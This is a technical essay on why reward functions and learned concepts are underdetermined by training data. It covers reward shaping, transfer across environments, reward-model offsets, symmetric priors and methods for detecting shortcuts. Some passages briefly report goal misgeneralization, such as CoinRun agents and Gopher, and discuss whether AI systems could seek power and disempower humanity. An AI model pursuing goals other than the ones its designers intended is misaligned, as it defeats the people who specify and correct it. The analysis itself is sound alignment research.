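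Even noiseless comparisons can fail to separate two reward functions. Suppose one route gives a reward of 1 on each of two steps, for a discounted total of 1.9, and another gives a single reward on the first step. Lowering that single reward from 3 to 2.5 changes no comparison, but lowering it from 2 to 1.5 reverses one because the reward drops below 1.9.

Skalse and Abate describe all these cases in the same way by allowing a transformation to treat each reward function differently, for instance by applying one potential to R₁ and another to R₂. This is convenient for proofs, but Belot's objection to loose definitions of symmetry applies, because any two reward functions that fit the same data are then related by some permitted transformation. What they call an invariance need not be a symmetry in any useful sense. Potential shaping is a better candidate for a symmetry, since we can state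 the rule before knowing the reward, although it doesn't exchange any states or actions.

### A change of environment

Designers often learn a reward function in one environment, such as a simulator, and use it in another. Nobody can guarantee good results if the new environment contains mostly unfamiliar states. Skalse and colleagues prove that a guarantee can also be impossible when the two environments have the same states and actions and differ only in their transition probabilities.

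In the example of redistribution, an action led to x or y with equal probability, and rewards of (1, 1) and (11, −9) for the two outcomes both averaged 1. Suppose that y becomes 90% likely in deployment. The first pair still averages 1, but the second now averages

0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−9) = −7.

If the intended reward was (1, 1) and the system learned (11, −9), the system will avoid an action it should take, even though no one could have told the two rewards apart by watching a demonstrator during training.

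Any number L would work in place of −7. The rewards for x and y must add up to 2 to fit the training data, and we can also require that they average L under the new probabilities. These two equations in two unknowns always have a solution when the old and new probabilities differ. For L = 100, the rewards are −122.75 for x and 124.75 for y.

The transfer theorem extends this to every action whose transition probabilities have changed. For any choice of average rewards for these actions in the new environment, some reward function has those averages and differs from the intended one only by redistribution in the old environment. Any data source that redistribution doesn't affect is therefore too ambiguous to guarantee transfer. Such sources include all behaviour that depends on the reward only through Q, such as optimal and Boltzmann-rational behaviour.

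A relabelling can cause the same failure. When x and y are equally likely, swapping them preserves the transitions and turns the rewards (11, −9) into (−9, 11). Both pairs average 1 in training. If y later becomes 90% likely, the first pair averages −7 and the second averages 9. This change breaks the symmetry, but only after the system has learned one of the two pairs.

Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. They prove that if the transition probabilities change even slightly, some reward functions that fit the same training data differ by 1 in the new environment.

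That result concerns the worst case, which requires extreme rewards when the change is tiny. If y becomes only 51% likely, the pair (11, −9) averages 0.8, which is close to the intended 1. For the average to fall to −7, the rewards would have to be 401 for x and −399 for y. A learner that keeps rewards within a moderate range has some protection against small changes, but little against a change to 90%.

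People who compare recordings of behaviour can see whether x or y happened, so the theorem doesn't apply to their comparisons. With rewards of (1, 1), they would be indifferent between two fragments that differ only in this outcome, and with (11, −9) they would strongly prefer the one with x. But if the new environment makes a previously impossible outcome possible, the learner can learn nothing about that outcome's reward from even perfect comparisons in the old environment.

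Changing the discount factor has a similar effect on potential shaping. With γ = 0.9, moving from A to B and staying there added 0 in total. If a designer keeps the shaped rewards but switches to γ = 0.99, the same behaviour adds 9 − 99 = −90, and with γ = 0.5 it adds 9 − 1 = 8. An agent that plans further ahead than the demonstrator will avoid B for no good reason, and one that plans less far ahead will seek it out.

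### Rewards that ignore the next state

One objection to the transfer theorem is that it relies on rewards that depend on what happens after an action, while many researchers use reward functions that depend only on the state and the action. Each action in a given state then has a single reward, so no reward can be redistributed among its possible outcomes. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and note that Q would then determine the reward function completely.

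The restriction helps only if it is true of the intended goal. Suppose the designer values x at 11 and y at −9. A learner restricted to a single number for the action will learn 1, which is correct in training but wrong by 8 when y becomes 90% likely. The designer can usually satisfy the restriction by adding states that record what happened, so that the reward is for being in x or y, but the learner then needs data about those states.

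Even when the restriction holds, it does not fully solve the problem for demonstrations. Skalse and Abate point out that potential shaping and redistribution can combine into a change that neither could make alone. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which usually depends on the next state s′. Redistribution can replace the first term with its average over the possible next states. The added quantity then depends only on the state and the action, so the restriction does not rule out the new reward function, and a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator behaves the same way under it as under the original.

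For example, suppose an agent in state s can choose "decline", which ends the episode with no reward, or "go", which earns no immediate reward but leads to x or y with equal probability. Every action in x or y ends the episode and has an intended reward of 1. Shaping with Φ(x) = −10, Φ(y) = 10 and Φ(s) = 0 changes the rewards to 11 in x and −9 in y. The average potential after "go" is 0, so the reward for "go" doesn't change.

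With γ = 0.9, going is worth 0.9 under both reward functions. All actions are equally good in x and y, so the demonstrator's choices there give no information about the rewards. But if y becomes 90% likely, going is worth 0.9 under the intended reward function and 0.9 × (−7) = −6.3 under the other. The ambiguity that the restriction was meant to remove therefore still exists, one step later.

The combined change is less powerful than free redistribution because each state has only one potential, which affects every action that leads to that state. If another action in s led to x for certain, shaping would have to change that action's reward by 0.9 × (−10) = −9. A designer who knew that this action had no immediate reward could then rule out the rival. The full-strength transfer theorem therefore requires rewards that depend on the next state, but demonstrations in one environment still can't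 guarantee the right behaviour in another without further assumptions about the reward.

### Wrong assumptions about the demonstrator

All the entries in the table assume that the learner has the right model of the person who provides the data. Real people fit none of these models exactly. For example, most methods assume that demonstrators discount the future by a fixed factor at each step, but much behavioural research suggests that people's discounting is closer to hyperbolic, with the steepest drop at short delays. Learning the model and the reward together from the same behaviour is even harder.

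Skalse and Abate ask which mistakes about the demonstrator are harmless. Suppose the demonstrator has reward function R* and behaves according to g(R*), but the learner assumes a different model f of how rewards produce behaviour. The learner then infers some R′ for which f(R′) = g(R*). The mistake is harmless if R′ is always equivalent to R* for the designer's purposes, for example if the two always have the same optimal policies.

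A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality can have the wrong β and still rank every policy correctly. If the demonstrator has β = 2 and the learner assumes β = 1, it infers rewards twice as large as they should be, which doesn't affect the ranking. Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong β is the only kind of mistake that always preserves the complete ranking. If the designer needs only the optimal policies, the learner can be wrong about much more, as long as the demonstrator takes every action at least sometimes and takes the best ones most often. Someone who chooses the best action 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random meets this condition, although the learner might rank the other actions wrongly.

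A learner that assumes optimal behaviour treats each mistake as a preference. Skalse and Abate prove that any departure from this assumption can lead the learner to infer the wrong reward function.

Mistakes about the environment are dangerous under all the standard models. Suppose an action leads to either x or y, and the demonstrator's rewards are 11 for x and −9 for y. The demonstrator knows that y is 90% likely, so the action is worth −7. A learner that believes the outcomes are equally likely infers that their rewards average −7. Rewards of −107 for x and 93 for y fit this, but at the true odds they average 73. The learner may then choose an action that the demonstrator was avoiding.

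A wrong discount factor causes similar trouble. Suppose a demonstrator with γ = 0.9 receives only the shaped rewards from the example with A and B. Every path from a given state is equally good, so the demonstrator moves at random. A learner that assumes γ = 0.99 can explain this behavior with a reward of zero everywhere. But at γ = 0.99, going to B and staying there gives a true return 90 lower than staying at A.

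Skalse and Abate prove that arbitrarily small errors in the transition probabilities or the discount factor can produce large errors in the inferred reward. Like the transfer theorem, this result concerns the worst reward function that fits. They acknowledge that a more probabilistic analysis could give better results, for example if the true reward is likely to be simple and the learner prefers simple rewards.

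They also consider small errors in the observed behaviour, which are unavoidable when a learner estimates a policy from a limited number of demonstrations. Suppose β = 1 and two actions have values 0.01 and 0. The demonstrator chooses the first action 50.25% of the time. If the values were swapped, it would choose that action 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point in the estimated policy is therefore enough to make the learner infer the opposite preference.

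Excluding very small rewards does not rule this out, because adding the same large potential to both reward functions makes the rewards large without making the preference any stronger. A person who barely prefers one action loses little if the system gets the preference backwards, but a learner that doesn't know β can't tell whether the preference is weak. A careless person with strong preferences can behave exactly like a careful person with weak ones.

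People who compare segments of behaviour may also use a different criterion from the one built into the learner. Under the usual model, partial return, people prefer the segment with the larger sum of rewards. Under a rival model, they prefer the segment with less regret, meaning the one whose decisions were closer to optimal. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) gives examples in which the two models favour opposite segments under the same reward function. If people judge by regret but the learner uses partial return, more comparisons will only increase its confidence in the wrong reward function.

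### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Reward models for language models usually learn from comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. The usual model, called the Bradley-Terry model, is the formula for noisy comparisons with β = 1 and scores in place of returns. Since only differences in score matter, we can add any number c(x) to the scores of all the answers to prompt x without changing the model's predictions. This number can differ between prompts, so a data set with 10,000 prompts leaves 10,000 numbers undetermined. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, therefore describes a reward model as a proxy learned from comparisons rather than "an absolute measurement device".

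This is a form of potential shaping, with the prompt as the starting state and the answer as the trajectory. Shaping subtracts Φ of the starting state from the return of every trajectory. Comparisons between whole trajectories from different starting states force Φ to be the same at all those states. Raters who only compare two answers to the same prompt don't impose this condition, so the offset can differ between prompts.

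A reward model may also use features of the prompt alone, such as its topic or difficulty. According to a review of the statistics, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), comparisons identify only the parameters that affect differences in reward. If a linear model has one weight for the answer's accuracy and another for the prompt's difficulty, comparisons can determine the first but not the second.

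The offsets are harmless for many purposes. They don't affect which of several answers to a prompt gets the highest score. They also needn't affect reinforcement learning, because the model can't choose its prompts, and raising the scores of all the answers to one prompt by the same amount doesn't favor any of them. Some training methods remove the offsets explicitly. The objective in *WorldPM* (2025), a study of large preference models, subtracts the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt and divides by the spread of those scores. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 then have the same effect as scores of 101, 102 and 103.

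The offsets do matter when someone compares scores across prompts. Suppose the answers to one prompt score 2 and 1, the answers to another score 1.5 and 0.5, and a developer keeps the two highest-scoring answers as training data. The developer would keep the best answer to each prompt. If the second prompt's offset were higher by 2, its answers would score 3.5 and 2.5, and the developer would keep both of those instead. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt fit both sets of scores equally well. The same problem affects any fixed threshold, such as a rule that sends answers scoring below zero to a human reviewer.

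In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured how much this matters for selecting data. They pooled answers to many prompts, kept the 30% with the highest scores, and checked their quality against human ratings. Their main data set was HelpSteer, in which annotators rated each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4.

In one experiment, researchers trained small reward models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, on four rated answers to each of 5,239 prompts. All the models learned how the answers to a prompt differed in rating. One version also learned to match its average score for each prompt to the answers' average rating. A second version received the same averages shuffled among the prompts, and a third received none. The researchers trained each version five times and tested it on 1,123 new prompts.

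| Larger model (1.7 billion parameters) | Correct averages | No averages |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of answers to one prompt ranked correctly | 75.3% | 76.1% |
| Helpfulness of the selected answers, compared with "no averages" | +0.118 | n/a |

The version without averages was slightly better at ranking answers to the same prompt, but it selected worse answers overall. The smaller model showed the same pattern, with a difference of 0.095 points in selection. Shuffled averages did not work as well as the correct ones, so the benefit came from the information in the averages and not merely from having an extra target. The gains are modest on a scale of 0 to 4, but they appeared in every matched pair of training runs. The results also show that a benchmark which only compares answers to the same prompt can favour a model that selects worse answers overall.

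A simple way to fix undetermined offsets is by convention. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mentions this option, along with using the scores only for relative comparisons. One natural convention is to make the scores of typical answers to each prompt average zero. This makes the scores unique but not correct, because typical answers to some prompts are better than typical answers to others.

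Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested a convention of this kind on six existing reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, they generated separate reference answers and subtracted their average score from the candidates' scores, which preserved every ranking within a prompt. Answers selected with the original scores had an average helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for answers selected at random. The subtraction lowered this average by 0.07 to 0.33 points, depending on the model. The average also fell for two Claude models used as judges. On a test of whether answers follow exact instructions, the subtraction lowered the selected answers' pass rate by 6 to 11 percentage points.

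The researchers also measured two ways in which the original selections fell short of the best possible one. Choosing the best number of answers from each prompt, while keeping each model's rankings within prompts, would have raised the average by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting those rankings as well would have added only about 0.04 to 0.06. Most of the shortfall therefore came from the comparison between prompts, which pairwise training leaves undetermined.

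The original offsets were still far from arbitrary, since removing them did so much harm. The two models that lost the most, 0.33 and 0.26 points, were trained on pairwise comparisons, while the three trained on individual ratings lost between 0.07 and 0.15. The models differ in other ways too, so this doesn't show that comparisons produce better offsets. But the pairwise objective doesn't favor any offset over another, so something else in the models or their training must have made these offsets informative.

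## Which of the equivalent interpretations training selects

Every trained reward model ends up with definite offsets, even though comparisons don't determine them. Training produces one system, so if several interpretations fit the data equally well, something other than the data must determine which one the system learns.

A Bayesian learner shows what the data can contribute. It starts with a *prior*, which is a probability for each candidate goal before any data arrive. It multiplies each prior probability by the probability that the goal gives to the observed data x, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The results are the *posterior* probabilities. If the intended goal R* and its twin gR* make the same predictions, they give every possible data set the same probability. That factor cancels, which leaves

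P(gR* | x) / P(R* | x) = P(gR*) / P(R*).

A symmetric prior gives a goal and its relabelled versions the same probability, so the ratio is 1 and all the versions that fit the data have equal posterior probability. In the example with two items, a learner given the total and the unsigned difference assigns 50% probability each to (3, −1) and (−1, 3). Each item then has an expected value of 1, so the learner has no reason to take A rather than B.

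The equation also applies to asymmetric priors. A learner that starts with odds of 100 to 1 for or against R* has the same odds after a million records.

For some ambiguities no symmetric prior exists. Potentials can be any real numbers, and no probability distribution is uniform over all real numbers, so a Bayesian learner has to favour some potentials over others. Redistributing reward between two outcomes, x and y, raises a similar problem. If x and y are equally likely, demonstrations can't distinguish rewards of (1, 1) from (11, −9). A common prior gives each reward an independent normal distribution with mean zero, and with a standard deviation of 10 it gives (1, 1) about 2.7 times the weight of (11, −9). Whether this helps or hurts depends on which of the two the designer meant.

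### A tie broken by the starting point

A neural network usually ends training with one interpretation instead of a list of probabilities. Suppose a network reads an "up" switch as 1 with probability u and a "down" switch as 1 with probability d, and its only feedback is whether two switches differ. For one switch of each kind, its probability of answering "differ" is

u(1 − d) + (1 − u)d.

If u and d are both exactly 0.5, this is 0.5, and a small change to either number alone leaves it there, so training by small improvements has no direction to follow. If the network starts at u = 0.51 and d = 0.49, raising u and lowering d both help, and training moves towards the intended mapping φ*. Starting at u = 0.49 and d = 0.51 moves it towards the reversed mapping φ′.

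Developers normally start a network with random weights, drawn from the same distribution for the output that means 0 and the output that means 1. Swapping the two outputs' weights turns any starting point that leads to φ* into an equally likely one that leads to φ′, so the two mappings should appear equally often over many runs. More training on the same comparisons only makes each network more confident in the mapping it started towards.

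Work on *ensembles*, which are groups of networks trained separately on the same task, supports this reasoning. In *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, Gerken and Kessel (2024) considered training data that include every transformed copy of each example, such as every rotation of a picture. They proved that the average prediction of infinitely wide networks then respects the symmetry at every stage of training, although the individual networks do not. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) shows that infinite width isn't essential. If the data and the distribution of random starting weights are both symmetric, the distribution of trained networks stays symmetric. Most individual networks still end up at solutions that aren't symmetric.

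### Errors that the rules permit but networks do not make

Training is equally likely to select each interpretation only if the training set as a whole is symmetric. A single label can have many interpretations even when the full set of labels does not, and Xu's experiments with handwritten digits show how much this difference matters.

Xu trained networks on pairs of digits, with only the sum or only the product as a label. The same small network read both digits and gave each value from 0 to 9 a probability. Training raised the total probability of all pairs of values that give the correct label. Xu ran each task with ten random seeds and 6,000 random training pairs per run, and tested every network on the same 2,000 new pairs, 20 for each combination of digits. In a control experiment, each position had its own network.

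| Task | Both digits right | Wrong digits, right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, one shared network | 19,353 | 0 | 647 |
| Product, one shared network | 19,398 | 94 | 508 |
| Sum, separate networks | 19,312 | 1 | 687 |
| Product, separate networks | 19,264 | 101 | 635 |

The middle column counts shortcuts. All 94 shortcuts in the second row occurred when the product was 0. Of the 49 answers that more than one pair of digits can produce, only a product of 0 has readings that fall into several orbits when each digit has its own relabelling. The shared networks produced no shortcuts in 34,800 tests on the other 48 answers.

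Using the same relabelling for both digits better matches a single shared network. Under that restriction, 12 more answers have several orbits: the even sums from 2 to 16 and the products 4, 9, 16 and 36. For example, a sum of 2 can be 1 + 1 or 0 + 2, and no shared relabelling turns two equal digits into two different ones. These 12 answers also produced no shortcuts in 12,000 tests.

A better explanation for these zeros than the orbits is that most shortcuts need two mistakes that compensate for each other. If a network misreads the 4 in 4 + 5, the answer stays right only if it also misreads the 5 as the one digit that keeps the sum at 9. The shared networks read about 97% of pairs correctly, so they misread any one digit about 1.6% of the time. If mistakes were independent, the networks would misread both digits in about one pair in 4,000, and few of those mistakes would compensate. The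 orbits don't explain the zeros, because the rule permits the wrong readings whether or not they share an orbit with the right one.

A network also could not make compensating mistakes consistently, because no consistent relabelling of the digits preserves all the sums or all the products. The networks therefore learned from the training set as a whole to read digits correctly. But when one digit is 0, misreading only the other leaves the product unchanged. In 66 of the 94 shortcuts, the network read the 0 correctly and misread the other digit as a different nonzero digit.

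Xu checked this explanation by simulating independent mistakes at each network's own error rates. In the simulation, 99.9% of the shortcuts also had a product of 0, so the arithmetic is enough to explain where they occur. It doesn't fully explain how often they occur, because the real networks averaged 9.4 shortcuts per run, compared with 6.2 in the simulation, and exceeded the prediction in all ten runs.

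The cause of the extra shortcuts is unclear. One possible reason is that training puts little pressure on the network to read the other digit correctly once it has recognised a 0. If a and b are the probabilities that the network gives to 0 for the two digits, its probability for a product of 0 is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). With a = 0.99 this is at least 0.99 whatever b is. But when Xu supplied the true digits for a quarter of the zero-product training pairs, the count was 101, compared with 94 without them. A penalty on uncertain readings had no effect either.

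Separate networks could learn a different relabelling for each position, but using them made almost no difference. All 101 of their shortcuts on products again occurred at 0. In their one shortcut on sums, they read 2 and 7 as 7 and 2.

Xu also changed the arithmetic so that 7 played the role of 0. The new operation adds 3 to each digit, keeps the last digit of each sum, multiplies the results and then reverses the shift, so any pair containing a 7 has the answer 7. After retraining, all 33 shortcuts occurred at the answer 7. The shortcuts evidently depend on the arithmetic rule rather than the shape of a handwritten zero.

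The CLE4EVR rule, which accepts two objects if they match in colour, shape and material, has a symmetry that covers the whole task. For example, swapping red and blue on both objects never changes an answer. Xu trained 20 networks on this rule with artificial inputs, each made of a random pattern for every attribute plus deliberately heavy noise. On 30,000 accepted scenes, the networks produced 20,223 readings that were wrong but satisfied the rule. All of them were in the same orbit as the correct reading. This was guaranteed because all 12 solutions form one orbit, so the result tests the software more than the theory.

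A network that settled on one of the 24 consistent relabellings at random would misread 11 out of 12 accepted scenes on average, and about two thirds of the readings here were wrong in this way. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because noise causes its own mistakes and Xu counted one scene at a time. But the contrast with the sums is large. A network that exchanges 4 with 5 soon gets other sums wrong, so training can correct it, but exchanging red with blue produces no errors that training could correct.

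### Simplicity

Many people expect training to favour simple goals. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a short post from 2022, gives an informal reason. In CoinRun, "go to the end of the level" seems to need fewer parameters than "pick up the coin and go to the end". This leaves more parameters free to vary, so the simpler goal takes up more of the parameter space and is easier for training to find. The post reports no experiments, and a commenter suggested that the order in which a network learns things may matter more.

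Even if this conjecture holds for CoinRun, it doesn't predict which of two mappings related by an exact symmetry training will select. Swapping the weights of a network's two outputs turns every set of parameters that implements φ* into one that implements φ′, so the two mappings occupy equal volumes of parameter space and neither is easier to find.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann describe a harder case, in which the learner must infer what a person wants without knowing how well the person pursues it. They represent the person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the person's rationality and biases. Even an observer who knows the person's policy π perfectly knows only that p(R) = π.

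Without further assumptions, any reward function fits, since a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π is compatible with all of them. The usual remedy is Occam's razor, which prefers the pair that a computer program can describe most briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann give three pairs that are nearly as short as any description of the behaviour can be:

- a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π, with a reward of zero for everything;
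- a planner that takes the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.

All three are useless as accounts of what the person wants. A sensible pair would have to specify how far each action falls short of the person's own goals. For example, irrelevant numbers people have just seen can affect how much they will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner has to include such details, and people from different cultures disagree about what counts as a bias. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible pairs are more complex than the useless ones.

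Their other result doesn't depend on the conjecture. Define the negated planner −p as the one that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R),

and the pair (−p, −R) produces exactly the same behaviour as (p, R). Suppose someone always chooses tea over coffee. One explanation is that tea is worth 3 to them, coffee is worth 1, and they choose the better drink. Another is that tea is worth −3, coffee is worth −1, and they reliably choose the worse one. An assistant that accepts the second explanation will bring coffee.

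Double negation applies one rule to every pair, so it is a symmetry by the stricter standard. Watching the person in more environments won't distinguish a pair from its double negation, since the two agree in all of them. A preference for simpler programs hardly distinguishes them either, because negating both parts adds only a few symbols to a program.

### Replies to the simplicity argument

One objection is that this reasoning would also undermine the use of simplicity to choose theories in physics. Every past event follows from ordinary laws and a starting state, but also from an empty starting state and a "law" that lists all the events. The list need not be much longer than the shortest program that generates the events, yet scientists still trust simple theories. On this view, a sensible account of a person may be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate their behaviour,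 in which case Occam's razor would select it.

This exposes a gap in the argument about the useless pairs, because showing that a sensible pair is complex doesn't show that it is more complex than its rivals. However, it barely affects the argument about the negated pair. A strict simplicity prior halves a pair's probability for each extra bit of description, so ten extra bits would make the negated pair about a thousand times less probable. But "take the highest" and "take the lowest" are about equally long in most programming languages, and any difference comes from the language rather than the person.

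A practical reply is to assume slightly more about people. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, first assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This excludes planners that behave arbitrarily in each environment, but not a person who consistently minimises −R*. They therefore also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the learner already knows the person's reward in some of the tasks. Either assumption rules out the negated pair, since someone who minimises their reward is far from optimal and a known reward of 3 for tea can't also be −3.

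They tested both versions on simulated people who moved around a grid and had biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence. The learner used a neural network to imitate the planner, then inferred rewards from behaviour. Learning the planner could give better results than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, so recovering the right answer was much harder than ruling out the reversed one.

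Armstrong and Mindermann accept this kind of solution. They call the extra assumptions *normative* because they concern what people want or what counts as rational, which behaviour alone can't establish. People constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes and often agree, so they must already share such assumptions.

### Learners with built-in symmetry

Some engineers build a symmetry into a learner. A robot that has learned to push a box north then needs no separate training to push it east. This helps only if the intended goal has the same symmetry.

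Tian, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer rewards from demonstrations by teams of robots. If rotating the whole scene by 90 degrees rotates the experts' actions in the same way, one demonstration can provide several. Four rotations and four reflections give eight versions of each demonstration. They prove that if the experts and the environment both have the symmetry, using it never raises the upper bound on the error in the inferred reward. The theorem compares worst-case bounds, not actual errors, but the method also learned effective policies from fewer demonstrations in simulations and on physical robots.

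Suppose a designer forces the learner to treat items A and B alike, and the only feedback is their total value of 2. The learner must then assign each a value of 1. If the intended values are (1, 1), the constraint has picked out the correct answer from the infinitely many that fit the total. If they are (3, −1), the constraint rules out the swapped values (−1, 3), but it also rules out the intended ones. Even if the learner were given the labels "A is worth 3" and "B is worth −1", its best compromise would still be 1 for each.

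Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, analyse the same averaging in reinforcement learning. A learner that assumes a symmetry effectively replaces each reward and transition probability with its average over all the symmetric versions of a situation. If an obstacle blocks the way east but not north, this average is wrong for both directions. The error spreads to other states because the value of each state depends on the states that can follow it. In the worst case, the error in the value estimates reaches 1/(1 − γ) times the largest one-step error, which is 10 times for γ = 0.9 and 100 times for γ = 0.99. In one grid example, a strictly symmetric policy failed to learn at all.

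Their solution trains two predictors of what happens next, only one of which must respect the symmetry. Where the two disagree sharply, the learner stops assuming the symmetry. In tests on grids, simulated walking and object handling, it outperformed methods that relied on the symmetry everywhere. But the predictors can disagree only if the training data reveal a difference. If the robot always takes both items or neither, a symmetric predictor gets every total right, and the learner has no evidence that A and B have different values.

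Learners also fail to find symmetries that their designers take for granted. Engineers can write the same robot command as a target position or as a change from the current position. In *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written*, Karim and Chlon (2026) trained a model on one notation and tested it on the same commands in the other. Its accuracy in picking the right action fell from 53.1% to 15.4%. Training on both notations raised accuracy on the second to 40.1% but lowered accuracy on the first to 44.3%.

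They also prove that a predictor forced to give the same answer for two descriptions of a situation does worse than one that uses the better description, by at least the difference in how well the two descriptions predict the outcome. If each description can be recovered from the other, the best possible predictor loses nothing. The two notations meet this condition when the model also knows the robot's current position. But two goals that differ only by a swap of A and B express different wishes, so a learner that must treat them alike loses the information the designer most needs it to have.

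### Whether pretrained models already know what people mean

The equal-posterior result requires a symmetric prior, and a pretrained language model doesn't have one, because it has learned from text in which "pedestrian" and "red light" play very different roles. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses this kind of knowledge to argue that such models are less likely to misunderstand their goals badly. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave moral reasons. He also points out that a language model can explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests would be a mistake, whereas the agent that made this mistake was very simple.

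The objection is strong when a relabelling would scramble everyday concepts. A model trained on captioned photographs is unlikely to swap pedestrians with traffic lights just because a stopping rule treats them alike. Pretraining may also supply the normative assumptions that simplicity can't. Human writing is full of judgements about what people want and where they go wrong, and almost none of it suggests that people aim for what they like least.

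Results from Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) offer some support, since the offsets of the reward models they tested were informative. Such reward models normally start from pretrained language models, which are a plausible source of the extra information. But comparisons between prompts were still the main reason the selected answers fell short of the best possible ones.

GPT-4o's refusal is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the model can recognise the intended goal when asked about it. A model may do this and still follow a different goal when it acts. Gopher, for example, had learned from a great deal of text and still asked "What's 6?" when it had nothing to ask. Gopher is old by current standards and the mistake was harmless, but the example shows that broad training on text doesn't by itself prevent goal misgeneralization.

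Thorstad accepts that goals will misgeneralize to some degree, but disputes the stronger claim that they will do so badly enough for AI systems to disempower humanity. Even if he is right, a model could still have one convention backwards.

Pretraining helps least with conventions. Light switches are usually on when up in the United States and when down in Britain, so general knowledge doesn't determine whether φ* or φ′ is correct for a particular panel. A company's private codes may not appear in any text. Karim and Chlon's robot models used a pretrained image encoder, but it didn't teach them that two ways of writing a command meant the same thing.

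Even if pretraining usually favours the intended reading, symmetric training data can't correct the cases where it doesn't. Suppose a system depends on 100 independent conventions, and its prior picks the right version of each with 99% probability. The chance that it has all of them right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and collecting more of the same data doesn't change that.

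## Whether tests or inspection can reveal the wrong interpretation

A developer who suspects that one of these conventions is backwards can use the specification alone to check whether the training data left it open. Because the specification fits both versions equally well, showing that the system got the convention wrong takes evidence that would differ between the two versions.

### Showing that a choice was open

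If the specification consists of formal rules, a solver can search for a second solution to them before training starts. Marconato and colleagues describe a companion tool, countrss, that estimates how many shortcuts a task allows. It encodes the task as a logical formula whose solutions are the mappings that always give the right answer, then estimates their number without listing them. The formula stays manageable only if the network processes each object separately.

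Another approach is to train several networks on the same data and compare the concepts they learn. If networks that fit the data perfectly disagree, the data allow more than one mapping. Agreement is much weaker evidence that only one mapping fits, because with the two switches, five networks with independent random starts all learn the same mapping one time in 16. Networks that start from the same pretrained model may also share a bias that makes them agree every time, whether or not it favors the intended mapping.

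Some measures of concept quality cannot detect symmetric mistakes. One of them, concept collapse, is the share of concept combinations that the network never outputs. If a driving network outputs "red light" for both pedestrians and red lights, it never outputs two of the four combinations, so its collapse score is 0.5. A network that swaps the two concepts outputs all four combinations and scores 0, the same as a correct network.

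### Spreading belief over the candidates

A network that has learned one of two equivalent mappings usually reports its concepts with high confidence. Marconato and colleagues call a system *shortcut-aware* if it is confident about the concepts that training determines and uncertain about the others. Shown one switch up and one down, a shortcut-aware system would give 50% probability to each of the readings (1, 0) and (0, 1).

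A network that gives each bit its own independent probability can't do this. If each bit has a 50% chance of being 1, each of the four possible pairs has a probability of 25%, and the network answers "differ" only half the time. A method called bears avoids this problem by training an ensemble of networks, pushing them to disagree with one another, and averaging their predictions. If half of them read "up" as 1 and half read it as 0, the average is evenly split, but every network still answers "differ".

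Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, get the same result from a single network by averaging over relabellings. Let G be a group of relabellings that never change the answer, and let p(c | x) be the probability that the network gives to the concepts c for input x. The new probability is

p̄(c | x) = (1/|G|) Σ p(g⁻¹c | x),

where the sum runs over every g in G. Suppose the network gives 97% to (1, 0) and 1% to each of the other three pairs. After averaging with the flipped version, (1, 0) and (0, 1) have 49% each and the other two pairs still have 1%. The probability of "differ" is 98% before and after. Averaging never changes the probability of an answer, because each relabelling only moves probability between readings that give the same answer.

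They tested this on handwritten digits from 0 to 5. The training labels showed only whether a digit was 0, was 1 or 2, or was 3, 4 or 5, so the group had 1 × 2 × 6 = 12 members. They measured the calibration error, the average gap between a system's confidence and its accuracy.

| Method | Networks | Correct labels | Calibration error on digits 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 99.6% | 0.588 |
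| The same networks, averaged over the group | 1 | 99.6% | 0.013 |
| Training towards equal probabilities | 1 | 99.5% | 0.054 |
| bears, best setting that kept the labels correct | 5 | 99.7% | 0.102 |

The comparison with bears favours averaging, since the researchers supplied the correct group and bears had to find the ambiguity through training.

Their other task resembles the two switches. Each input was a pair of digits, and the label showed only whether one was odd and the other even. Of 20 networks, 11 learned the reversed convention, which is close to the half expected from symmetric starting points. The researchers also combined the networks into two ordinary ensembles of ten. One had a calibration error of 0.589 and the other 0.005. The second did well only because its members happened to split evenly between the two conventions.

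An averaged system's output can show users which concepts to distrust, and a controller can leave the power on when the probability is 50%. But users can't tell from the averaged system whether the original network learned the wrong interpretation. Averaging removes the only evidence of this, because a network that learned φ* and its mirror image, which learned φ′, give the same output once averaged.

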